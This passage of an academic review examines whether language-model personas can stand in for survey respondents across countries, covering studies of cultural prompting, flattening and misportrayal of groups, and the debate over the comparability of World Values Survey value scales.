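Only the first factor on the right comes from the model. GPT-3's predictions gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the 2012 vote, against 40.4% in the survey, and Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7%. For 2020 they gave Trump 47.2%, against 41.2%. This was the largest error of the three, and the only one for an election that GPT-3's training data, which ended in 2019, could not cover. Its predictions still matched 89% of individual respondents that year, but most backstories made this easy by stating the person's party. Among independents who leaned to neither party, the match rate fell to 53%, little better than chance.

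Argyle and colleagues set a standard they call algorithmic fidelity, which requires more than accurate totals. The relationships between attitudes and backgrounds in the model must also mirror those in the human group. This standard is closer to human-model equivalence than to the practical view. They limited their conclusions to American politics and did not expect the model to reproduce individuals.

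Later evidence supports the restriction to groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* matches 14,000 personas to respondents from 28 European countries and compares their answers to 15 attitude questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average for people with the same profile. Real people's answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with that average, so the model was a better guide to the typical answer than a real person with that profile. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with those of the individual behind each persona. Even a forecaster who knew the average for every profile would reach only 0.44, because the profile explains about 19% of the variation in people's answers.

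Some researchers still try to predict individuals' answers accurately. In *Beyond Demographics*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) have a model infer a respondent's Myers-Briggs personality type from demographic data and then reason as someone of that type would. On American WVS answers, this method produced exact matches 38.1% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 37.0% for the best rival method, and 47.0% compared with 31.5% with the Chinese model Doubao-1.5-pro. Agreement beyond chance was at most 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. Many psychologists doubt that Myers-Briggs types exist, but on the view that personas need only predict answers, this is no objection if the predictions improve.

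In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries. They collected 2,556 questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's international surveys, and asked an Anthropic model how someone from a given country would respond. The model therefore had to predict that person's answer, whereas a persona prompt tells it to answer as that person. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people who chose it, and averaged the similarity over all questions. They did not combine answers into a dimension, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel out.

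Naming a country in the prompt made the model's answers most similar to that country's, but its answers to individual questions could still be badly wrong. Without a country, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. With Russia in the prompt, the probability rose to 73.9%, far above the roughly 31% of Russians who gave that answer. The model gave 0.5% to the answer that such sex is acceptable, which 42.1% of Russians chose. Durmus and colleagues also note that surveys written for people have limited validity as measures of a model.

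Tao and colleagues used the Inglehart-Welzel map, rather than separate questions, to compare five GPT models released between 2020 and 2024 with 107 countries and territories. When the prompt didn't name a country, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Cultural prompting, which names the country, brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries, GPT-4 to 78% and GPT-4 Turbo to 81%. It reduced the average distance from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, but only from 2.39 to 2.11 for GPT-3. The remaining errors were large. With cultural prompting, GPT-4o's average distance was 1.57, about the same as its distance from Uruguay without it, and its distance from Taiwan grew from 2.40 to 3.94.

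Later work has found unprompted models in the same part of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad could place 10 of their 12 models, including four from Chinese developers, and all 10 were in the self-expression half. They could not place the other two because those models refused some questions. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings of the prompt, so it made no predictions for them.

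Naming a country in the prompt brings newer models much closer to the survey. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how the population of each of 40 countries would divide over the answers. Naming the country reduced the average distance between the models' answers and the survey's from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24, on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. This is a reduction of 61–71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the study by Tao and colleagues. Better models may not fully explain the difference, because the studies also used different countries and scoring, and Tao and colleagues asked for one answer from an average person instead of a distribution.

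The same models were less accurate about change. Their estimates for a country most resembled a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement, and including the latest survey's year in the prompt did not make them more accurate. This matters to forecasters, who presumably want to predict the next survey's results.

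Other recent work shows less progress or does not yet address the problem of cancelling errors. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4 and finds that both still diverge meaningfully from human samples. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Tao and colleagues' map and distance calculations and extends them to open-weight models and to DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically. An automatic search for the shortest distance will accept any set of answers that leads to the right point on the map, including wrong answers whose errors cancel out.

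### Personas built from measured values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* is perhaps the most thorough attempt to improve the forecasts themselves. It bases personas on real respondents' answers about their values instead of on country names and demographic traits. The researchers took the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and had a language model write a sentence beginning with "You" for every possible answer. Each persona combines the sentences that match one respondent's answers. To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents, built a persona from each one's answers, recorded the probability that the model gave to each option of a new question, and averaged these probabilities across the personas.

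The forecasts were worse when the researchers asked only for sentences that would produce the right answer than when they also asked for hedges against broader inferences. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality need not be conservative about everything else, but a model tends to predict that they are.

The researchers tested 12 models on 35 other WVS questions. They chose nine countries from the edges of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan) and added the United Kingdom as a typical Western country. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual average answers, divided by the scale's range. Value personas had smaller errors than generic, country and demographic prompts for most combinations of model and country. The largest gains were in countries that training data represent poorly, such as Ghana. Existing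 prompts already did fairly well for the United Kingdom, so the gap between well and poorly represented countries narrowed substantially. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a great deal but value personas only modestly.

The averages improved, but the simulated answers were still too uniform. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore add a correction:

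qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is the value that restores the original average. Suppose a model gives a question's four options probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%, for an average answer of 2.98. A temperature of 2 lowers the third option to 56% and the average to 2.88. The correction brings the average back to 2.98, with probabilities of about 4%, 16%, 57% and 23%. For each question, the researchers chose the temperature that worked best on all the other questions. The resulting distributions were much closer to the human ones.

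These results support the practical view, with some limits. At least nine of the 35 test questions are closely related to the ten used to build the personas. A persona that includes the importance of God makes religious attendance easier to predict, and one that includes the acceptability of abortion does the same for divorce. But the gains extended to most questions, so this overlap cannot explain all of them. The method also needs survey answers from the country it simulates, so it can add questions to an existing survey but cannot replace one. The researchers compared their personas only with other prompts, not with simple statistical methods such as averaging neighbouring countries, which has outperformed personas in other tests.

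The personas use answers to the ten questions behind the two disputed WVS dimensions. The dispute is less of a problem for prediction because the method never adds the ten answers into a score, so they don't have to reflect the same two underlying values in every country. Each answer does have to be related to the respondent's other answers, and the model must have learned how. Each of the ten questions reduced the prediction error on average, and together they reduced it in every country.

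Persona prompts still assume equivalence, because a Ghanaian and a Swede who choose the same option receive the same sentence, as if the answer meant the same in both countries. The question about national goals measures how far people rank free speech and participation above order and stable prices. Including it strongly improved the forecasts for Japan and Sweden but worsened those for Colombia and Puerto Rico, which suggests that the assumption can fail. The answer may reflect something different in Colombia, or the model may have learned what goes with it mainly from countries like Sweden. The forecasting errors alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A forecaster can simply drop the question for Colombia, provided she has enough Colombian answers to discover that it worsens the forecasts.

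## The view that personas give an outsider's picture of a group

Some critics think personas would misrepresent groups even if every survey question worked the same way in Jordan, in Sweden and on a language model. A model's portrayal of a Jordanian has to come from text, and much of that text is written about Jordanians rather than by them. The critics therefore expect the persona to resemble a foreigner's impression and to leave out most of the disagreement among Jordanians.

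Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) distinguish misportrayal from flattening in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. A persona misportrays a group when its answers are closer to what outsiders think of the group than to what members say. It flattens the group when its answers vary less than members' answers do. Either fault can occur without the other. A thousand simulated Jordanians could all give the same answer and still match the average answer of real Jordanians, or they could have the wrong average but disagree as much as real Jordanians do.

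### Who wrote the training text

People rarely state their nationality when they write. A Jordanian who posts a recipe doesn't usually say that she is Jordanian, so a model is unlikely to associate her post with the word "Jordanian". The word appears instead in news reports and travel guides, which anyone may have written. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a prompt naming a group evokes text about the group, which outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written.

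Text written by a group's own members is also biased. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) repeats the warning that training text comes from a highly selected pool of people who write in public and choose what to say. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.

If authorship matters this much, a model built in a country should represent its people better, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) cites a study of six models built for Indian languages, which were no closer to Indian values than Western models were. The average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the six. The paper attributes this to the Western-dominated text that every model working in English learns from, wherever its developers are. Yet according to *AtlasNLP* (2026), Indian institutions produce a large share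 of the language datasets about India. Models learn mainly from web text rather than from such datasets, which may be why the datasets make little difference.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models on World Values Survey questions. A Chinese persona moved the American models slightly further towards Chinese respondents than it moved the Chinese models. This seems to count against the authorship argument, but the Chinese models may have started closer to Chinese respondents and had less room to move.

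### Closer to outsiders than to members

Wang and colleagues tested their argument with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models also answered as members, 100 times per question. All answers were free text, and the researchers used six similarity measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

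One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. With six measures and four models, each identity had 24 comparisons. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, which gave 48 comparisons, the count was 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision said it might not be able to see the border. The researchers found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

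Personas do give an outsider's picture of a group, but not consistently. Members' and outsiders' answers also often did not differ significantly, and in those cases it means little that a model's answers are closer to one group's.

An experiment with names gives the authorship argument some direct support. Unlike a group label, a name often appears next to text written by the person it refers to. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the model's answers often moved closer to those of Black men themselves, though not with every model tested. Names helped less for White men and women.

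None of the 16 identities was a nationality, but other researchers have found stereotypes in national and regional personas. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gave four models 110 nationality personas and found that the emotions the models attributed to people overgeneralised cultural norms. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Middle Eastern personas dwelt on religion when they described themselves. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, the gap between male and female personas was larger for Saudis than for Americans. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues had 193 people and five open models rate 50 identity groups, and found that the models matched people's ratings much better for some nationalities than for others. But these studies do not show that the stereotypes came from outsiders, since people also hold stereotypes about their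 own nations.

### What people believe about their own nation

Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 personality scales. Any two raters from the same culture agreed only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.17. However, individual quirks cancel out in an average, and the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

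k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where *r* is the agreement between two of them. With 81 raters per culture, as in this study, 0.17 becomes 0.94. Each culture had a clear and stable picture of itself.

The researchers then compared these pictures with personality tests of actual people, using observers' ratings of 11,479 people in 47 cultures and self-descriptions by 25,732 people in 30. The median correlation between beliefs about national character and measured traits was 0.04. The beliefs also exaggerated the differences between cultures. The typical German-speaking Swiss was rated 28 points higher on conscientiousness than the typical Indonesian, while the largest measured gap between any two cultures was 8 points. Canadians and Americans described their typical compatriots in nearly opposite terms, although their measured profiles were similar. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the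 study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reports the same for Italy, where northerners and southerners both believe they differ in ways that personality ratings do not show.

A language model also combines the impressions of many people, so its persona of a country could be just as stable and wrong. Consistent answers across prompt wordings would not show that the answers are accurate. More text by insiders might not help either, because these raters were describing their own nations.

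*National character stereotypes mirror language use* gives a more specific reason to doubt this view. The researchers took the words most typical of Canadian tweets and those most typical of American tweets, and asked people what someone who used each set would be like. Across 30 traits, the differences between the two imagined speakers correlated at 0.85 with the differences between the national stereotypes. A model could therefore learn the stereotype of Canadians from what Canadians themselves write.

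The parallel has limits. People may know their compatriots' values better than their personalities. An Egyptian, for example, can know without a survey that most Egyptians consider God important. Terracciano and colleagues also assume that a personality test works the same way in dozens of cultures, and advocates of equivalence question this kind of assumption. The researchers address one version of this worry, that people rate each other by local standards. If they did, all national averages would be alike, but the averages varied, and self-descriptions broadly agreed with ratings by others. However, a translation error that affected both the self-description and observer-rating versions of the test could still go undetected.

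*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) further complicates the parallel. The paper concedes that its models may only be repeating stereotypes. But if national stereotypes are unrelated to measured traits, repeating them would not reproduce the measured differences. The models may have drawn on a more accurate source, perhaps published test results.

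### Less varied than the group

Wang and colleagues found flattening much more consistently than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did, for every question and on nearly every measure. The answers were sorted into five categories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of them in 100 attempts. Part of this gap may come from the sorting, because people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models'. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

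Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards a model for likely answers at the expense of rare ones. This explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70% of texts answer a question with yes and 30% with no. If the model gives yes a probability of *q*, its average penalty in training, called cross-entropy, is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.61 when *q* is 0.7 and 1.39 when *q* is 0.99, so training favours the true split over an exaggerated one. The later training that turns a model into an assistant is a likelier cause of flattening, and Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models. Researchers can also cause flattening through the settings they choose. At a temperature of zero, a model that has learned the 70–30 split perfectly will answer yes every time.

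Alignment scores can hide the problem, or even be higher because of it. Suppose 70% of real respondents say yes to a question, and a persona's traits don't help predict who they are. Personas that say yes 70% of the time will match the real respondents in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while personas that always say yes will match them in 70%.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, studied what happens when developers train models to raise this kind of score. They further trained six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on WVS answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. They then had the models answer 31 questions as other respondents, using the same kind of persona prompt as AlKhamissi and colleagues. They measured alignment as the soft score between a persona's answer and the real person's, and diversity as 1 minus the soft score between two personas from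 different countries, so diversity was high when those personas disagreed. They multiplied both measures by 100.

Training raised every model's alignment, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. It also reduced the diversity of the models' answers from between 17.5 and 31.2 to between 0.5 and 10.6, compared with 37.9 among the real respondents. The models used two or three different options per question before training and between one and two afterwards, while people used 3.6. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models defaulting to a safe middle option, but that does not fully explain the result, because the majority answer, "trust somewhat", would have earned a higher soft score.

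The diversity measure does not isolate cultural differences. If half the people in every country said yes to a question, two people from different countries would disagree half the time, even though the countries had the same distribution of answers. A fall in diversity can therefore mean that the model has lost differences between countries, differences within them, or both. The experiment also gave small models additional training, so it did not test prompting alone. Even before this training, however, the models were less diverse than people, and the better-aligned models tended to be less diverse than the others.

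### When averages are enough

For many purposes, flattening does no harm. A ministry that wants to know which of several policies is most popular needs averages, and these can be accurate even if the personas understate how much answers vary within the group.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran a strict test of this in the Baltimore area. They gave GPT-4.1 the traits and earlier answers of 1,271 residents, and registered its predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. When they were ranked by variance, the model's correlation was only 0.31. The simulated answers also varied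 less, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 for the real answers. Sampling noise can't explain the low correlation for variance, because the variance rankings from two random halves of the real respondents were almost identical.

Experiments provide similar evidence. The economist Steve Bickley describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

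These successes do not rebut the claim that personas misportray a group, because that claim concerns the group's average answer. The Baltimore personas also contained each resident's answers to 258 questions, which is far more information than a country's name. A researcher who needs the spread of answers may do better to skip personas and ask the model for the percentages directly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that models describe the distribution of a group's answers better than they simulate it.

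### Interviews instead of labels

If the group label is the problem, researchers can replace it with what individuals say about themselves. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then took the role of each participant and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

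With only demographic traits in the prompt, the model gave the participant's own answer 60.4% of the time. Picking the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. A short self-description by the participant did no better, at 59.7%, but the interview and surveys together raised the match to 72.8%. When asked again two weeks later, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The fuller prompts also closed 57% of the gap in variance between the demographic personas and real people.

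Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, obtained smaller gains from life histories. When they gave Llama-8B the profiles of 2,000 WVS respondents, its answers differed more between social classes, and less within each class, than people's answers did. They then used 15 waves of a British survey to give 100 simulated people individual histories, partly through the prompt and partly through additional training. Compared with plain profiles, this reduced the shortfall in variety within groups by 25–37% on three models. Putting randomly chosen life events in the prompt achieved over a third of that improvement, so some of the added variety had little to do with the person's actual life.

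Longer lists of demographic traits are a poor substitute for such material. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, adding gender and age to Saudi and American personas reduced the difference between the countries. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) objects even to rich personas, because they keep an identity fixed while real people behave differently across situations. Park and colleagues have shown that interviews restore some of the differences between people, but these are separate from the variation within one person.

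The interview results partly support the critics' point, because it was information from the people concerned that improved the personas. A researcher would therefore have to interview Jordanians before simulating them this way.

### Newer models

Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and expected newer ones to have the same faults as long as developers kept training them on online text in the same way. Later evidence mostly supports this prediction for flattening. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models released up to mid-2026 and found that their simulated respondents still varied too little and answered too consistently from one question to the next. The demographic personas of Claude Opus 5.5 also varied too little.

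*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) is an exception. Its language models preserved 84–85% of the variance in people's answers, while a random forest, a standard statistical method, preserved 72%. This suggests that some flattening comes from prediction in general, since any method that gives everyone with the same profile the average answer for that profile will produce less variety than real people do.

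Misportrayal is harder to judge because a measure of variance cannot detect it. Researchers could test whether newer models still portray Jordanians the way outsiders do by repeating Wang and colleagues' comparison, using Jordanians who describe themselves and foreigners who imitate them.

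## Are World Values Survey scores comparable across countries?

Researchers who place a persona on the Inglehart-Welzel map treat the positions of the real countries as known. Several political scientists and methodologists doubt those positions, because WVS value scales usually fail tests of measurement equivalence. Welzel and Inglehart reply that the tests do not suit their scales, and the two sides have argued about it since 2016.

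### What the tests found

In *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey*, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) used all the WVS data from 1981 to 2014 to test the map's two axes and Welzel's newer indices of secular and emancipative values. They concluded that the survey's value orientations are mostly not comparable, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies" (quoted in Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values*, 2018). They thought Welzel might be getting closer to concepts that work across the world, but found that his scales did not have the properties he and Inglehart had described.

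Alemán and Woods had less evidence on emancipative values than on the other scales. Welzel sorts countries into ten cultural zones, but they reported results for only four, three of which contained a single country each. They also used 11 of the 12 items and two of the four components.

Sokolov therefore tested the full index in all ten zones, with data from the sixth wave (2010 to 2014). The index has four components with three items each:

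- Autonomy: choosing independence and imagination, but not obedience, as qualities that children should learn.
- Choice: finding homosexuality, abortion and divorce acceptable.
- Equality: disagreeing that education matters more for boys, that men should have priority when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders.
- Voice: giving priority to free speech, to people's say in government, and to their say at work and in their communities.

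The index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one item's loading was negative, below 0.3 or statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in some zones Sokolov had to drop items to get the model to run. The pattern of loadings also differed between the three zones that contain the world's most developed countries, so the problem is not limited to poor or non-Western societies.

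The "choice" component did much better. Its items had high loadings in all ten zones, and it passed an approximate Bayesian test of metric and scalar invariance across the zones and across all WVS countries. Sokolov warns that the method was new and its rules unsettled. In the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values*, he cites only the early, more lenient limit for the prior variance. The test across countries could also include only those that asked all three questions, and in the sixth wave Egypt and Kuwait each left out at least one.

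The index only partly overlaps with the map. Both use the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and both draw on people's goals for their country and the qualities they want in children, but the index has nothing on God, happiness, trust or national pride. Sokolov's results, both the success of "choice" and the failures, therefore don't automatically apply to the map. The evidence on the axes themselves is the study by Alemán and Woods and an unfinished attempt by the survey methodologist Maksim Rudnev and his colleague Hermann Dülmer. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that their models of self-expression values never converged, which he attributes to too much non-invariance.

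### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Welzel and Inglehart argue that random errors in individual answers cancel out in a country's score, which averages the answers of a thousand or more people. They point out that the components of their indices correlate much more strongly across countries than across individuals, and attribute the difference to these errors.

Sokolov replies that some errors are common to a whole country. He splits an answer into three parts:

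answer = the person's view + the country's bias + the person's random error

Averaging removes the last part but not the middle one, which can come from a translation, an interview method or a response style. Suppose that nearly everyone in two countries agrees or strongly agrees with a statement, so that both countries should average about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in the first country prefer extreme answers and people in the second avoid them, the first average will approach 4 and the second will approach 3. These averages are about three and two points above the bottom of the scale, so an analyst will conclude that the first country is almost 50% more supportive, although the two hold the same view. Sokolov chose this example for its clarity and notes that measured differences in response style between countries are often not large.

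A bias of this kind can also inflate the correlation between two sets of country scores, since the same habit often affects several questions. Suppose the bias is unrelated to people's real views and accounts for a share *w* of the variation between countries on both questions. Then

observed correlation = (1 − w) × true correlation + w × correlation between the biases

If the true correlation between two questions is 0.3, their biases correlate at 0.9, and *w* is 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.54. If the biases were unrelated, it would be 0.18. Sokolov thinks the inflated case is typical, and in his simulation country-level error could easily make a correlation twice as strong across countries as across individuals.

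Sokolov could test how much this matters in practice only with "choice", the one component whose scale was good enough to correct. Correcting countries' average "choice" scores for measurement error changed their correlation with the share of people willing to fight for their country from −0.499 to −0.443, and their correlation with an index of effective democracy from 0.809 to 0.701. The raw scores seem to have exaggerated both relationships, but neither disappeared. Sokolov expects larger distortions in the other components, which he could not correct because they had failed the weakest test. The corrected figures also depend on his factor model being right, which Welzel would not accept.

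Bratt's trust scores for European countries changed even less when he adjusted them, but the simple averages made the differences between countries look more certain than they were. In the latest round of the European Social Survey, the overlap between countries' confidence intervals for political trust was 5.5% with simple averages and 10.1% with adjusted scores. His scales also fit the data much better than the emancipative values index did. Their CFI was at least 0.99 in every round, while the index never reached 0.95 when Sokolov pooled all countries.

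### Do the items define the index?

All these tests assume a reflective measure, whose items are signs of an underlying value. Welzel and Inglehart say that their index is formative instead. Bratt illustrates formative measures with a survey of drinking. Researchers can add up the units of alcohol people drink in beer, wine and spirits, and the total is valid even if the three amounts are uncorrelated.

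Emancipative values work in a similar way, according to Welzel and Inglehart. Theory defines a range of freedoms, the 12 items cover different parts of it, and the score measures a population's overall support for them. If Ugandans who accept divorce are no more likely than others to want independent children, Welzel and Inglehart see that as a fact about Uganda rather than a fault in the index. They add that the index describes societies, where culture takes shape, and was never meant to measure a consistent trait in individuals.

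Rudnev objects that a middling score is impossible to interpret. A score of 0.5 could mean tolerance of homosexuality without any wish for independent children, the reverse, or a moderate amount of both. Welzel accepts that two countries can reach the same total with very different combinations of values, which he calls compositional substitutability. In his answer, which Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he argues that the totals are equivalent as long as they have the same consequences.

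Sokolov's data on democracy partly test whether the index's components can substitute for each other. Across about 60 countries, effective democracy had a correlation of 0.830 with the full index, 0.809 with "choice", 0.730 with "equality", 0.579 with "voice" and 0.568 with "autonomy". Once either "choice" or "equality" was in the regression, "voice" had no significant effect. "Choice" and "equality" together explained 66.1% of the variation in democracy, compared with 68.5% for the full index. For this outcome at least, the components are not interchangeable, because a country that gained a point on "voice" and lost one on "choice" would keep the same total, but we would expect it to be less democratic. This is only one outcome, though, and the separate effects are hard to estimate with so few countries and such closely related components.

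Sokolov also doubts that anyone treats the index as formative in practice. A researcher who knew only how much beer and wine a country drank could not work out its consumption of spirits. But the way people use the emancipative values index suggests that, if the next wave of the survey left out all the questions on one of its four components, they would estimate a country's score from the other three, as if all four were signs of the same thing. Rudnev similarly objects that Welzel defended the index in a 2012 exchange by showing that its items had similar loadings in ten cultural zones, which would be irrelevant if the items did not need to correlate.

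Meuleman and colleagues find the theoretical case for the formative reading too thin, and fault Welzel and his co-authors for not discussing its drawbacks. One drawback is that researchers lose a way to detect faulty items. When items are supposed to correlate, an item that doesn't is a sign of a bad translation or a misunderstood question. A formative index doesn't require its items to correlate, so it lacks this check, although it needs comparable items just as much. If a glass of wine holds 125 millilitres in one country and 250 in another, adding up glasses can rank the countries wrongly, whether or not wine drinkers also drink beer.

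Measurement specialists on both sides seem to consider formative indices legitimate where they are appropriate. Sokolov himself later treated the WVS scale of authoritarian notions of democracy as formative in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, and he thanks Welzel and Inglehart for the inspiration in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys* (Sokolov, 2021). Calling an index formative removes only the requirement that its items correlate, however, and does not show that people in different countries answer those items in the same way.

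### What closed scales do to correlations

Another of Welzel's arguments is relevant even to someone who considers the index reflective. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023, online 2021) argue that a main source of non-invariance is that survey questions have a lowest and a highest possible answer. When a country's average is close to either end, its answers have little room to vary, and answers that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything.

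Take two yes/no questions about whether a practice is acceptable. In some country, 5% of people accept the first practice and 50% accept the second. The correlation will be highest if everyone who accepts the first also accepts the second, so that 5% accept both. It is then

(0.05 − 0.05 × 0.50) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.23

The two answers are linked as strongly as they can be in that country, yet the correlation is weak by any ordinary standard. In another country, where half the people accept each practice, the same perfect overlap would give a correlation of 1. The limit on the correlation also limits the loadings. In a model with one factor, the correlation between two items equals the product of their standardised loadings, so two equal loadings could not exceed 0.48 in the first country but could reach 1 in the second. An invariance test would indicate that the questions work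 differently in the two countries, even if everybody understood them in the same way.

In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024), a study of attitudes to sexual emancipation, Zhirkov and Welzel find that differences between countries' factor solutions reflect little more than how widely answers are spread within each country. Countries with extreme averages tend to have a narrow spread, which goes with weak factor solutions. Zhirkov and Welzel therefore reject declaring a concept incomparable because it failed an invariance test.

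Meuleman and colleagues answer that factor models for ordered categories are a known remedy. These models assume that people's leanings vary continuously and that a person says yes once their leaning passes a threshold. A rare yes then indicates a high threshold rather than a weak link. Suppose 1,000 people answer the two questions above and their leanings follow a normal distribution. If the two leanings correlate at 0.5, about six of the 50 people who accept the unpopular practice should reject the popular one. If they correlate at 0.8, hardly any should. The ordinary correlations would be low in both cases, at about 0.17 and 0.23, but an analyst can tell the cases apart by counting the people who accept only the unpopular practice.

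The remedy has too little data when almost all answers fall at one end of a scale. If only 1% of the sample, or ten people, accept the unpopular practice, we would expect fewer than one exception among them in both cases. The map's question about God has this problem in Egypt, where only the 39 respondents who answered below 10 can show what goes with such an answer. Welzel has a good point about such questions.

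His argument is weaker for the emancipative values index as a whole. Nine of its 12 items have ordered categories, and Sokolov used an estimator designed for them, so treating yes/no answers as continuous numbers does not fully explain the failures he found. Sokolov also found some negative loadings. A ceiling can shrink a positive correlation but cannot make it negative, so these loadings need another explanation, such as translation, response style or a real difference in what the answers express.

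In *Against the Mainstream*, their reply to critics, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) strengthen their claim. The earlier article called closed scales a main source of non-invariance, but they now call non-invariance an artifact of differing averages on such scales, and offer a mathematical proof. They criticize multigroup factor analysis "especially in its mainstream version", which leaves some room for the remedy that Meuleman and colleagues recommend. They conclude from the proof that a failed test is inconclusive when averages differ widely. This is reasonable, but it does not make the scores comparable, so someone who wants to compare Jordan with Sweden still needs other evidence.

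Bratt's work gives two further reasons not to rely too much on one test. He tested 12 European countries in every round of the European Social Survey. Some items failed repeatedly, but the set of loadings and intercepts that differed between countries changed considerably from round to round. Some of the differences found in a single test may therefore be due to chance. Bratt also studied a change made during the pandemic, when nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completion questionnaires, which probably lowered the trust people reported. He used this change to check whether an invariance test would detect answers that were not comparable, and concluded that invariance does not guarantee equivalence.

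### Do links with outside facts settle the matter?

If tests of the items are inconclusive, researchers can look at what the scores predict, as Welzel and Inglehart recommend in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. Across some 100 countries with more than 90% of the world's population, their value scores explain 60% to 80% of the variation in several dozen indicators of economic development, cultural heritage and institutional performance. In later work, Welzel and other co-authors add that non-invariance does not affect these links.

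Meuleman and colleagues argue that testing the index against democracy is circular, because comparing many countries' scores with how democratic those countries are already assumes that the scores are comparable. They also give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree with Welzel that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but argue that bias can also produce exactly the correlations a theory predicts. The "equality" items show how this could happen. The emancipative answer to all three is to disagree, so if people in poorer countries tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, their "equality" scores will be too low, and the index will track national wealth more closely than people's real views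 do. Fischer and colleagues support their case with earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and WVS data on "choice". The "choice" example matters because that component had the best results in Sokolov's tests.

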